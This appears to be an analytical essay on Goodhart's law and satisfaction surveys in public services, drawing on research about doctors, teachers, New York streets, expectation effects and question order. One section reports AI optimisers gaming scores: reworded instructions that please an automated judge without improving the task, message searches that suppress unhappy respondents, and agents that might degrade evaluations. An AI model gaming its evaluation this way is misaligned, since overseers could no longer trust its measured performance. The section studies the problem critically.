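In the regressional form, a score is quality plus random error, so picking the highest scores also favours errors that raised them. Patient surveys contain a lot of such error. Roberts, Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding high and low patient experience scores in primary care*, analysed 7,721 patients' ratings of 105 English family doctors and their practices. Differences between doctors accounted for 1.1% of the variation in overall satisfaction, and differences between practices for 6.0%. The remaining 92.9% came from differences between patients of the same doctor and other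 residual sources. A doctor needed 53 ratings for an average reliable enough for high-stakes use. On the same figures, if a doctor with five ratings scored ten points above average, the best estimate of the real lead would be about three points.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this form of the problem as the easiest to correct, because a statistician can use Bayes's rule to pull extreme scores back towards the average. Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. Both are right, because the correction improves the estimate of how good the top scorers are but does not show which of them were lucky.

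Extremal Goodhart occurs when a score that works in the ordinary range stops working at the extremes. *Rating Communication in GP Consultations* compares patients' ratings of family doctors with those of trained raters. Doctors whom patients rated poorly generally got low ratings from the trained raters too, but a very high score from patients was not good evidence of a high standard, perhaps because patients are reluctant to criticise their doctor. With enough ratings, patients still ranked the doctors fairly well. It is therefore safer to use satisfaction scores to rank offices than to conclude from Beijing's 97.7% that its service is close to perfect.

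In the causal form, someone raises a score by changing something that affects the score but not the goal. *What Are We Measuring?* compares satisfaction scores for the same group of emergency doctors at two sites. Patients' overall satisfaction averaged 4.65 out of 5 at the quieter site, where waits were shorter, and 4.30 at the busier one. The busier site also had a somewhat larger share of urgent cases, so waiting may not explain the whole difference. The doctors controlled neither the waits nor the mix of cases. A hospital could raise a doctor's score by changing the rota, without making the doctor better.

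Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people manipulate a score to serve their own aims. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a restaurant that pays people to write good reviews. A township office could similarly ring residents before the hotline does and ask them to say they were satisfied. Managers in the English health service gamed waiting-time targets in comparable ways.

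*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the original law was not about random error. The categories also overlap. If the benefits office left out unfinished cases because somebody thought those clients had nothing to rate yet, the effect was causal, and if the manager left them out to get a bonus, it was adversarial. The mean is 4.25 in both cases, but the remedy differs. Someone who made an honest mistake will probably correct it when an auditor points it out, while a manager after a bonus will look for another way to raise the score.

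### What happens as the pressure grows

A score can become less informative without doing any harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this the benign case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, which treats the score as the goal plus an error and works out what happens to the goal as someone selects for higher and higher scores. If the goal and the error are independent, both follow a bell curve, and the goal's variance is three times the error's, then each extra point of score comes with about three quarters of a point of real improvement, however far the selection goes. Among the very top scorers, though, the correlation between score and goal falls towards zero.

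El-Mhamdi and Hoang separated the weak form of Goodhart's law from the strong, harmful one by assuming that the error in a score was independent of the goal. The newer paper drops that assumption and gives an example in which selecting for high scores drives the goal to its minimum, because some errors are enormous and the largest tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Survey rules can create this pattern. An office that served 90 of its 100 clients badly could survey only the other ten and report a perfect 5.

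### When an AI system tests thousands of variants

A human manager has to think of leaving clients out of the survey, and shame or a colleague's objection may prevent it. A program that tests variants and keeps the highest scorer can do the same without anyone having thought of it. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimiser can exploit a flaw in a scoring system without understanding it. He reports a change to an AI system's instructions that raised its pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task.

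The more messages the benefits office tests, the more likely it is that one of them will raise its score without making clients more satisfied. Suppose one message in a thousand does this by discouraging unhappy clients from answering the survey. A team that writes ten messages has about a 1% chance of including such a message, while a system that tests 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. The system's log might show only that one version scored best. This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing why the score rose.

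Large searches also produce winners that were only lucky. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models people who make many attempts and report only the best, and notes that AI encourages this by making each attempt easier. If the benefits office tried 1,000 wordings on 100 clients each, and none had any effect, the best would still average a little over 4.25 by luck, about as much as the office got by dropping 20 clients. In a second trial on new clients, that wording's average would fall back to about 3.8. But a second trial would not expose the message that puts off unhappy clients, because the message would put off the unhappy clients in the new group too.

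A small pilot can also succeed when the full system would fail. Wahi calculates an example with five possible outputs, in which the scorer rates two rare, poor outputs highest. Picking the highest-scoring of a few candidates raises true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. With thousands of candidates, true quality falls towards 0.10, because the sample nearly always contains the poor output that scores highest.

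*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that the gap between a score and what it measures is a property of the proxy rather than of the optimiser's intent, which seems right, and that the gap widens with optimisation pressure, which is not always true. If a scorer overrates every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and Wahi notes that selecting for its scores then does no systematic harm.

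More capable systems might also manipulate a score deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied AI trained on a stand-in for human ratings, and concludes that its models were too weak to do this but that later ones might be able to. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents will move from gaming an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. The benefits office's score could become unreliable well before that, through ordinary trial and error.

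### When a score holds up

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a proxy needs testing under the pressure it will face, though not every proxy becomes harmful. A survey that tracked quality closely while nobody's pay depended on it has not yet had that test.

One way to protect the score is for the manager to use it only to find faults, with no bonus or public ranking attached. The office then has little to gain from changing who gets the survey, but it also has less reason to make repairs.

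Independent sampling protects against some kinds of gaming but not others. If an outside body surveyed a random sample of all applicants, including those still waiting, the office could no longer gain 0.45 points by leaving people out. But it could send the soothing message to all 40 badly served clients. If they all raised their scores from 2 to 3, the mean would be 4.2, still higher than the 4.1 the office would get from ten repairs.

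The score must therefore also be hard to raise without improving the service. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some scoring rule can motivate the effort its designer wants if and only if people cannot get better measured results by shifting that effort to unwanted actions. Combining measures can help. Buying reviews raises a restaurant's ratings and paying people to visit raises its visitor count, but better food raises both. The benefits office's ratings could similarly be combined with an outside inspection of randomly chosen case files, whose results would improve with repairs but not with a soothing message. Keeping the formula secret is a weaker remedy, because people can learn a lot about it from the decisions it produces.

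*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) shows that even a score based on symptoms of quality can encourage real improvement if improving the cause is easier than faking the symptom. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), those just short of a pass mark tend to choose manipulation over improvement because it takes less effort, even though it is less certain to work. This is a reason not to attach large rewards to a single threshold. AI makes soothing messages very easy to produce. It could also make repairs easier, for instance by finding lost forms or spotting wrong decisions, and an office that used it that way would have less reason to game its score.

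Even a score that met all these conditions would not measure whether clients could appeal. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest protecting work that is hard to measure by giving it to one worker and the easily measured tasks to another. A government could judge the benefits office partly by its ratings and leave appeals to a separate tribunal whose members gain nothing from a high score.

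## Surveys compared with service records: how far satisfaction tracks quality

To test how closely satisfaction follows quality, researchers need an independent measure of the same service, such as inspection results, exam marks or death rates. They have argued about these comparisons for nearly half a century, and much of the argument goes back to Brian Stipak, who warned of "potential misuse as a performance indicator" in the subtitle of *Citizen Satisfaction with Urban Services* (1979). American cities had begun to survey their residents, and officials could easily treat the answers as a measure of each department's performance. Van de Walle cites Stipak for the point that a service can improve without satisfaction rising. A parks manager judged by the score could therefore lose a bonus despite good work, or keep it despite years of neglect.

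Other researchers defended surveys in the same journal a few months later. Stipak himself asked in a second article that year whether there were sensible ways to use residents' ratings.

### What 36 studies found

Hsu and Lu (2024), in *Do citizen perceptual measures align with archival performance measures*, pooled 362 estimates from 36 studies of the relationship between citizens' ratings and official records. The two kinds of measure were generally only weakly correlated. The correlation was relatively weak even when the records covered what a service produced or achieved, rather than what it spent. Hsu and Lu recommend using both kinds of measure together.

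Correlations range from −1 to 1, and social scientists often call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. At a correlation of 0.2, differences in service records would account for only 4% of the variation in satisfaction ratings.

A weak correlation among individuals can still leave room for a good ranking of offices. In the study of English family doctors by Roberts and colleagues, differences between practices accounted for 6% of the variation in patients' satisfaction. Suppose all of that 6% reflected real differences in quality. One patient's rating would then correlate with the practice's quality at √0.06, or about 0.24. The average of 100 patients' ratings would correlate with it at

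√[0.06 / (0.06 + 0.94/100)] ≈ 0.93

Averaging helps this much because one patient's bad mood cancels out another's good one, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone at a practice shares. If residents across a district have learned to expect little and rate their clinic generously, surveying a thousand more of them will give a more precise average that is still too high.

Averaging probably explains part of a much more favourable result from the OECD. In *Serving Citizens*, Baredes (2022) compared satisfaction with health care, education and justice in 13 countries with 22 objective indicators, which she combined into five factors. The factors accounted for 81% of the change in satisfaction. She concludes that satisfaction can accurately reflect how services perform overall. But 13 countries are few for an analysis with five factors, and national wealth could improve both the services and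 people's opinion of them. A country's average is also little help in judging a particular benefits office. Baredes warns that managers can't tell from a general score what to fix, and that treating the score as the goal leads to "tunnel vision".

### Clean streets in New York

The best-known case of citizens and officials agreeing concerns litter. New York City has long sent inspectors to rate its streets and pavements, under a programme described in the Mayor's Office of Operations' *Evaluating Municipal Services*. In *Measuring Street Cleanliness*, Van Ryzin, Immerwahr and Altman (2008) compared the inspectors' scores with residents' ratings from a citizen survey and found that residents tended to give better ratings where the inspectors had found cleaner streets.

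Street cleaning is unusually easy to judge. Residents and inspectors look at the same pavement, can recognise rubbish without training, and can see the result as soon as the sweepers have gone. By contrast, someone refused a disability benefit may need a lawyer to tell whether the decision is correct. The New York result is therefore good evidence that people can rate what they see every day, but much weaker evidence that they can rate services that mainly make decisions.

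Even when residents and inspectors agree about which streets are cleaner, they may disagree about how clean those streets are. When New York City reported in 2022 that only 1.5% of its streets were "filthy", Rahmanan (2022), in *A new study claims NYC streets aren’t that dirty*, expressed disbelief and pointed to the piles of rubbish on the kerbs. Both could be right, since the figure depends on how much litter makes a street count as filthy. A student quoted by the local news site Gotham Gazette had a more damaging complaint, that the scores did not match the enormous difference he saw between Greenwich Village and Bushwick. His is only one person's impression, set against a whole survey, but the inspectors' data have had faults. According to the City of New York's *Scorecard Ratings*, a software error left some ratings from November 2018 to July 2019 incomplete, and the city could not recalculate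 reliable citywide scores for that period. The New York City Independent Budget Office's *Whose Streets You Calling Dirty?* suggests using a survey of residents and business owners alongside City Hall's own assessment, since they pay for the service.

### Satisfied patients and death rates

Patients can judge whether a doctor listens, but they often cannot tell whether a scan or a prescription is good for them. Doctors who want to please patients might therefore order unnecessary care. Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, looked for signs of this in a national survey that followed American adults for two years. They used answers from 51,946 people who had seen a doctor in the first year. These patients reported how often doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time, and they rated all their health care from 0 to 10.

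In the following year, the most satisfied quarter of patients had 8.8% higher total spending than the least satisfied quarter, 9.1% higher spending on prescription drugs, and 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. The researchers also had death records for 36,428 of the patients, covering 3.9 years on average. The death rate was 26% higher among the most satisfied than among the least satisfied (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic disease, self-rated health and earlier use of care.

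Fenton and colleagues suggested that satisfied patients may get more optional treatment, which carries risks. They also considered that very ill people might depend more on their doctors and so appreciate them more, but thought this less likely because the satisfied patients reported better health. When they excluded people who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases, the satisfied patients' extra risk of death rose to 44%.

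The health researcher Ron Hays, who favours patient surveys, was not persuaded. Hays (2015) points out in *Can patients be satisfied to death?* that the estimated effect would make a good experience with a doctor more dangerous than a major chronic disease. He relies on a reanalysis of the same data, *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2014), which separated deaths that good medical care might have prevented, only 21% of the total, from deaths it could not have prevented. The most satisfied patients had a 26% higher risk of unpreventable death, which was statistically significant, and a 23% higher risk of preventable death, which was not.

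The lack of significance for preventable deaths is weak evidence, because there were only about 270 of them and the two estimates are almost equal. The result for unpreventable deaths is more informative, because if satisfied patients also died more often from diseases that no doctor could have cured, the cause is more likely to be something about the patients than their care. Two other findings suggest the same. If satisfaction were harmful, lasting satisfaction should have done the most harm, but people in the most satisfied quarter in both years had a risk of death only 9% higher than people in the least satisfied quarter in both years, and the difference was not significant. Of the five questions, only the one about time with the doctor predicted death by itself, and doctors plausibly spend more time with patients who are very ill.

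Fenton's group then repeated its analysis with 92,952 people in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019). The group found no link between satisfaction and death after adjusting only for social and demographic differences. Once it also adjusted for health status, the most satisfied quarter had a 57% higher risk of dying, and further adjustment for disease did not reduce it. The link was significant only in women, so the researchers now suggested that some characteristic of highly satisfied women might explain it. People who rate their doctors generously may also rate their own health generously, in which case they would be sicker than others who report the same health.

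Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* (2021). They measured how often the patients of 100,743 American primary care professionals received eight services that usually do no good, such as early scans for ordinary back pain. They took the satisfaction ratings from an almost entirely different sample of patients, so that one person's illness or cheerful temperament could not affect both measures.

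Patients whose doctors' practices involved more useless care were not meaningfully more satisfied. Across ten groups of doctors, ranked by the amount of useless care, average ratings on nearly every question differed by less than 0.06 points on a ten-point scale. The exception was waiting time, where the group with the most useless care scored about 0.45 points lower. The patients were in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, so younger patients might react differently.

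This is reassuring about patients but less so about satisfaction targets. Fenton and colleagues cite evidence that doctors are more likely to order such scans when their pay depends more on patient satisfaction. If doctors believe that scans please patients, a satisfaction bonus could lead to unnecessary scans even if the belief is wrong.

The wider evidence on patients' experience is also more favourable than the death rates. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014), a review that Hays co-wrote, reports that patients with better experiences follow medical advice more closely, have better clinical outcomes and are safer in hospital. The claim that satisfaction kills patients is therefore poorly supported, but none of these criticisms refutes the narrower claim that a high satisfaction score does not guarantee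 good medical care.

### Student ratings and later learning

Universities use students' ratings to help decide which teachers to promote. Comparing ratings with learning is usually difficult because students choose their teachers, and able students may choose different teachers from other students. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) avoided this problem by using data on 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy from 2000 to 2007. The academy assigns students at random to sections of its compulsory courses.

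Carrell and West concentrated on introductory calculus, where all students followed the same syllabus and sat the same exam. Each professor marked the same question for every student, so a lenient professor could not inflate the marks of a whole class. The students then had to take later courses in mathematics, physics and engineering that relied on calculus. This let Carrell and West estimate each professor's effect on calculus marks and, separately, on marks in the later courses.

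Students of higher-rated professors did better in calculus but worse in the later courses. Professors' rank in student ratings of how well they helped students learn correlated at 0.36 with their effect on calculus marks and at −0.31 with their effect on later marks. The professor who ranked last for effect on later marks ranked sixth in the student ratings. Students of senior and more experienced professors tended to do worse in calculus and better in the later courses.

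All the professors saw the exam in advance. Less experienced professors may have taught mainly what it covered, while experienced ones may have spent time on ideas that became useful only later. Carrell and West also suggest that the experienced professors' students may have done better later because those who got poor calculus marks worked harder afterwards to make up for them.

A professor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus marks by only about 0.6% of the available points. Ratings on all six questions were negatively related to later learning, but only three of these relationships were significant at the 5% level. An earlier version of the paper, which covered all subjects, reached the milder conclusion that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement. The finding that higher ratings go with less later learning therefore depends mostly on calculus at one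 military academy, though Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar negative relationship at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to teachers at random.

The students could judge what they observed reasonably well, and their ratings did follow how much they had learned for the immediate exam. But they filled in the form before anyone knew how they would do in aeronautics. A post-transaction survey has the same limitation. A client may be delighted that an office settled her claim in a day, then discover a year later that it paid her the wrong amount and wants the money back.

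### Why ratings and records disagree

Many people who answer general surveys have not used the service lately, and Van de Walle notes that recent users' ratings stay closer to their actual experience. Without a particular experience to go on, people rely more on their general view of government. Researchers call this influence of an overall impression on a specific judgement a halo effect. A well-run clinic could get lower ratings because its patients dislike the government. Asking people about public services in general first can be enough to lower their ratings of particular ones.

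People who have used a service do not necessarily report their experience accurately. In *The importance of subjective data for public agency performance evaluation*, Shingler, Van Loon and colleagues combined survey answers with internal data from an American state agency that investigates disputes between customers and utility companies. How long clients thought their dispute had taken was among the strongest influences on their satisfaction. An agency could therefore speed up its work without changing its score if clients did not notice the improvement.

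Patients may also notice different things from those a hospital would most like to improve. *Organization and Quality of Emergency Thoracic Surgical Care in Multidisciplinary Hospitals* (2026) analysed the answers of 255 patients in a study of emergency chest surgery in Almaty, Kazakhstan. Patients who had complications had about one ninth the odds of giving a higher satisfaction rating compared with those who did not. Slower diagnosis had no statistically significant effect on ratings, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one.

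Under the expectancy-disconfirmation model, satisfaction also depends on how a service seems to compare with what a person expected, so two towns with identical services can report different scores if their residents' expectations differ. Van de Walle thinks expectations have risen as people have become used to what private firms offer, which could keep a score flat while a service improves. American residents consistently rate fire departments above road repairs, partly because firefighters are popular, so a mayor who moved money from road repairs to fire departments because of these scores would partly be rewarding popularity.

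Survey results also depend on who responds. Only 41.9% of the people approached for the survey used by Sanghavi and colleagues did so. Statisticians can give more weight to groups that respond less, but they cannot assume that a group is always more satisfied or always less satisfied than others. The review *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites studies in which women were more satisfied than men, one in which men were more satisfied, and others that found no difference. Weighting by sex or age will not help if the people who were treated worst are the ones who did not respond.

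All of this can make a weak correlation look like the citizens' fault, but the official measure may be the poor one. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of records)

Reliability here means the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. If the true correlation between satisfaction and quality is 0.6, and the surveys and service records each have a reliability of 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.3. Random error in the records would contribute as much to that drop as random error in the surveys.

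Even death rates, which seem highly objective, can be an unreliable measure of hospital quality. Some hospitals treat sicker patients than others, so analysts adjust the rates to account for this, but different methods of adjustment can single out different hospitals. The review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* found that some studies correctly identified poor hospitals, while others missed them or wrongly identified good hospitals as poor.

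An accurate service record can also measure the wrong thing. In the 1990s, the Fund for the City of New York held 15 focus groups with 151 residents about their concerns with city services. According to Gotham Gazette, the residents ranked street condition near the top, higher than most experts would have. A department judged on other things could have met every official standard while these residents remained unhappy, and the weak correlation between satisfaction and service records would have reflected a fault in the standards. The fund responded by starting a project on the smoothness of the city's streets.

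## Experiments that raise satisfaction without changing the service

Two people can apply to the same housing office, wait the same ten days and get the same decision, yet one may be pleased and the other disappointed. Researchers can't easily explain the difference from service records, because people who expect more from an office often differ in other ways, including how well it has treated them before. Experimenters avoid this problem by keeping the service the same and randomly assigning people to see different information, wording or question orders, then comparing the groups' satisfaction ratings.

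A government could use the findings of these experiments in three ways, which deserve very different judgements. It could give people honest information, meaning true facts that help them judge a service. It could change the presentation, for instance by rewording the same facts. Or it could manipulate people, either by leaving them with a false or one-sided picture or by influencing them in a way they would reject if they understood it, which is Bernard Williams's test.

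### The expectancy-disconfirmation model

Marketing researchers had used the expectancy-disconfirmation model to study private firms' customers for decades before Van Ryzin (2004), in *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services*, applied it to a survey of New Yorkers. In the model, a person starts with an expectation, E, of how good a service will be. They use the service and form an impression of its performance, P. They then compare the two. The gap, P − E, is called disconfirmation, and it is positive when the service turns out better than they expected. Satisfaction, S, can depend on all three:

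S = a + bP + cE + d(P − E)

Here *a* is a starting level, *b* is the direct effect of performance, *c* is the direct effect of expecting more, and *d* is the effect of being pleasantly or unpleasantly surprised.

Suppose *a* is 2, *b* is 0.5, *c* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.5. Amina and Paul both apply to the housing office, and both judge its performance to be 6 out of 10. Amina had heard bad stories about it and expected a 4. Paul had read a glowing description on its website and expected a 9.

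| | Performance (P) | Expectation (E) | Gap (P − E) | Satisfaction (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 6 | 4 | +2 | 2 + 3 + 0.4 + 1 = 6.4 |
| Paul | 6 | 9 | −3 | 2 + 3 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 4.4 |

If the website had led Paul to expect a 4, his satisfaction would have been two points higher. To get the same gain by improving the service, the office would have had to raise his rating of its performance from 6 to 8. A manager judged by the score would find it much easier to edit the website.

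But this depends on the numbers. The equation can also be written as

S = a + (b + d)P + (c − d)E

so lower expectations raise satisfaction only if *d* is larger than *c*. One reason *c* might be large is that people who know little about a service may fill the gap with what they expected of it, a suggestion of Van Ryzin's that Thau, Mikkelsen and Favero (2025), in *The Effect of Performance Failures on User Satisfaction*, discuss. If *c* were 0.6 instead of 0.1, Paul would be more satisfied than Amina by half a point.

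The second equation also shows why researchers find the model hard to test. If they calculate the gap by subtraction, they can estimate only *b* + *d* and *c* − *d*, and many combinations of *b*, *c* and *d* fit the data equally well. They can instead ask people about the gap directly. Ireland's Institute of Public Administration (IPA) reproduces one such question in *Measuring Customer Satisfaction in Local Government*, in which people rate from 1 to 7 how far local services have fallen short of their expectations or exceeded them. The IPA also reports research from New Zealand in which whether a service met people's expectations was the most important driver of satisfaction. However, a person who ticks "exceeded my expectations" may only be repeating that they are pleased. Favero and Kim, whom Thau, Mikkelsen and Favero cite, argue that disconfirmation is not really distinct from expectations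 and performance.

### What the pooled studies show, and a scandal in Denmark

*The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model and Citizen Satisfaction with Public Services* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the first meta-analysis of research on the model in public services. Its results supported the model across studies, but researchers' design choices affected the results, and the studies covered only some types of public services.

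A study's design could affect how much performance seems to matter. Many experiments describe an invented office in a few sentences. A respondent who knows only that its permits arrive late has little else to base a rating on. For this reason, Thau, Mikkelsen and Favero think such experiments may exaggerate the importance of performance. Surveys of real users have the same problem as most student ratings, which is that people often choose the provider they rate.

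A Danish scandal provided a test with real users. In October 2018, the National Board of Social Services, which gives grants to charities and local governments, was about a week into a satisfaction survey when the public learned that a senior employee had embezzled 117 million kroner (about $18 million) over 25 years. The money was meant for organisations like those answering the survey. Thau, Mikkelsen and Favero compared answers from before and after the news. They used a survey from the same weeks of 2020 to allow for differences between early and late respondents.

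Average satisfaction was about 61 on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimated effect of the scandal was a fall of 1 point, or a rise of 2 points after adjusting for who responded. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the adjusted one makes a fall of more than 5 points unlikely.

The respondents may have been reasonable. The survey asked about their full experience of applying for, receiving and administering grants, and they could have thought well of the staff who handled their own grant while being appalled by the theft. The survey also left out organisations that had never won a grant. But a minister who relied on this score to judge whether the agency was well run would have seen no sign of a problem.

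### Promising less and promising more

If disappointment lowers satisfaction, an agency might try to raise satisfaction by promising less. Whether that works depends partly on what people mean by an expectation. *Interpreting expectations* distinguishes predictive expectations, about how a service will be, from normative ones, about how it should be. Someone can predict that the housing office will take two months while believing it should take two weeks.

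James (2011), in *Managing Citizens' Expectations of Public Service Performance*, tested whether information could change what citizens predict a service will be like and what they think it ought to be like. In a field experiment on local government, he told some citizens about excellent performance and others about poor performance. The good news raised their predictions, and the bad news lowered them by more. Neither changed what people thought the service ought to be like.

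James measured expectations in this experiment, not satisfaction, so it shows that an agency can lower people's predictions but not that doing so makes them happier. People's standards stayed stable, which he thinks makes them less likely to accept a poor service passively and more likely to be dissatisfied and respond. This is modest evidence against the worry that citizens' preferences adapt to whatever they get. But the experiment tested only a single leaflet, and decades of poor service might still change people's standards.

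*Citizen Satisfaction. Testing Basic Propositions of the Expectation-Disconfirmation Theory*, a conference paper, reports experiments that tested the effect on satisfaction directly by lowering people's expectations. According to the model, this should have raised their satisfaction, but it did not always do so. The way the researchers described an organisation's economic conditions also changed people's reports of the service they had already received, which surprised the researchers. In the model, people compare their impression of the service with their expectations. If a few words of context can shift both, it is hard to predict what lowering expectations will do.

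Van Ryzin's New York results give managers even less reason to promise less. Expectations and disconfirmation were both fundamental to satisfaction, but his modelling suggested that managers should promote high expectations as well as good services. One explanation is that people notice what they expect to find. Suppose each extra point of expectation raised perceived performance by half a point. Paul, who expected five points more than Amina, would then rate the office's performance at 8.5. With the original weights, his satisfaction would be 6.9 and hers 6.4, even though the office had treated them identically.

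Another possible explanation is that high expectations in New York were partly a sign of good service, since James found that people expect more from services that have performed well in the past. In that case, an advertising campaign would not have the same effect. Van Ryzin's survey data cannot fully separate these explanations. Even so, an agency that planned to please people by promising less could not count on success.

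An agency that truthfully warns applicants of a two-month wait helps them plan. If it expects to take two weeks but says two months to pleasantly surprise them, it is manipulating them. The false warning could also put some people off applying, and a survey taken after the transaction would never reach them.

### The same facts and the same questions

Olsen (2015), in *Citizen (Dis)satisfaction*, ran two experiments with 3,443 Danes from a nationally representative sample to test whether the way an agency states its score affects how people judge the service. Some read a satisfaction rate for hospital patients, such as 90%, while others read the equivalent dissatisfaction rate, 10%. Those who read the dissatisfaction rate judged the service much more negatively. This seems to be partly because negative information affects people more than positive information, since the dissatisfaction rate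 lowered evaluations by more than the satisfaction rate raised them.

This effect comes from presentation, because both groups could work out the same facts. It affects how the public judges hospitals rather than how patients rate their own treatment, but politicians who publish only the 90% satisfaction rate will still get a kinder judgement. People who had worked at a hospital or had seen satisfaction rates before reacted less strongly to the dissatisfaction rate, so experience may weaken the effect. Publishing both figures would be an easy remedy.

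The order of questions in a survey can change satisfaction scores. Van de Walle and Van Ryzin (2011), in *The order of questions in a survey on citizen satisfaction*, gave Americans different versions of a questionnaire about local services. The order changed their reported satisfaction with particular services and with local government overall. It also changed which services seemed most closely related to overall satisfaction, which officials use to decide what to improve. A city could therefore spend money on its parks instead of its buses because of the order of the questions.

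In their experiment, people were less satisfied overall if they had rated specific services first. In *Question order bias revisited*, Thau, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) found that people who rated specific services first gave higher overall ratings. They used the 2018 survey of the Danish agency with the embezzler. Its 460 respondents dealt with the agency professionally and might have had firmer opinions than the general public. In this survey, the links between specific and overall ratings stayed fairly stable whichever came first.

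The likely reason is that the American survey asked about separate services and the Danish one about parts of a single service. People who have just said that the application form was clear and the payment arrived promptly may carry those favourable answers over to the agency as a whole. After rating the libraries and the fire department, however, they may judge the city government by comparison with them. It is hard to predict which question order will produce the higher score, but an agency that wanted one could find out by trying both.

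Such effects are typically around 0.2 standard deviations, according to Thau, Mikkelsen and Favero. In the Danish survey, that would be about 5 points out of 100. Question order affected that agency's score more than the news that an employee had been stealing from its grants for 25 years.

Changing the response scale can also change the score. The IPA guide notes that average ratings are generally lower when a question asks people to compare a service with their expectations or with an ideal than when it asks how satisfied they are. An agency that switched from a comparison question to a satisfaction question could therefore report a higher score even if the service had not improved.

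The researchers who tested question order were measuring a bias so that others could avoid it. An agency that chose the order that gave the highest score would be manipulating the people who read the results, such as ministers and voters, more than the people who answered. If every office used the same questionnaire, switching to that order would probably barely affect their ranking, but it would make this year's scores look better than last year's. Keeping the wording and order fixed, or randomising the order every time, would prevent this.

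### Showing people the work

Much government work goes unseen. Someone who reports a broken street lamp may be at work when the city repairs it, and may never connect the working lamp with the report. In *Surfacing the Submerged State*, Buell, Porter and Norton (2017) tested whether people would think better of government if it showed them its work, a practice the paper calls operational transparency.

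Buell and colleagues' best evidence comes from a phone app that Bostonians used to report potholes, graffiti and unshovelled pavements. Until September 2014 the city only marked finished cases as closed. A new version of the app then let workers attach a photograph of the completed job. The researchers followed 21,786 users over 25 months and found that people sent about 0.8 more requests a month after receiving a photograph. Much of this increase came in the first month, and the longer-lasting increase was about 0.4 requests a month. The journal version of *Surfacing the Submerged State* (2021) reports that users who received photographs sent 60% more requests over 13 months than users who received none.

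The photographs are a good example of honest information because a resident can walk to the corner and check that the pavement is clear. The photographs also made people more demanding, which a government that only wanted residents to stay quiet would not welcome. But the app study was not a randomised experiment, because the work teams chose whether to post a photograph. Teams that took the trouble may also have done better repairs.

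The 2017 estimates imply that a photograph was followed by a lasting rise in requests only among people who had seen the city close more than about 60% of their previous requests. Below that level, the fitted curve shows a fall in requests, though a simple curve of this kind is unreliable at the extremes.

The researchers also recruited 125 people in and around Boston to look at a website about service requests. Everyone saw how many requests the city had recently received, recently closed and left open. One group saw only these totals, a second also saw a map with pins for the recently opened and closed requests, and a third saw the same map with pins added for the whole backlog. People who saw the map of recent activity scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on trust and on support for government programmes than those who saw only totals. Buell and colleagues put the gains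 at 14% and 12% in the journal version. People whose map included the backlog showed no clear gain over those who saw only totals.

The map that built trust showed the city's activity vividly and its unfinished work only as a number at the bottom of the screen. Nothing on it was false, but a city that tested both maps and kept the one with the higher trust score would end up hiding its backlog. That would be manipulation by selection, even if no official had decided to mislead anyone. But people who saw the backlog trusted the city no less than people who saw only totals, so the honest map would not have lowered trust in Boston compared with having no map. With about 40 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of trust.

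In another study, 554 Americans watched one of two five-minute videos. One showed a cartoon settlement called Anytown growing into a prosperous city as its government built roads, cleaned up pollution and inspected restaurants. The other was an excerpt from a computer game. People who watched the Anytown video scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on trust in government and were more willing to support higher taxes for domestic programmes. But they were not significantly more willing to give up part of a possible $100 prize as tax.

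Anytown is closer to advertising, although Buell and colleagues treat it as operational transparency too. The video can inform viewers by reminding them that real governments build roads and inspect restaurants, but it does not show whether their own government does these things well. A corrupt city could show it as easily as an honest one and expect a similar gain.

In field experiments, James and Moseley (2014) told residents how their local government was actually performing on household recycling, both in absolute terms and compared with others. Information about high performance raised residents' opinion of the service, and information about low performance lowered it. Some of these figures will therefore lower a government's score, which is a reason to let someone outside the agency choose what to publish.

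### Replies written by AI

The newest experiments change the wording of government letters. In *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, Zhang and Nie (2025) showed 220 citizens in China replies from government agencies, some of which an AI system had reworded. The replies dealt with service requests, policy questions, complaints, suggestions and emergencies. Citizens found the AI-modified versions clearer and more polite, and reported more satisfaction, more trust and a stronger sense of empathy.

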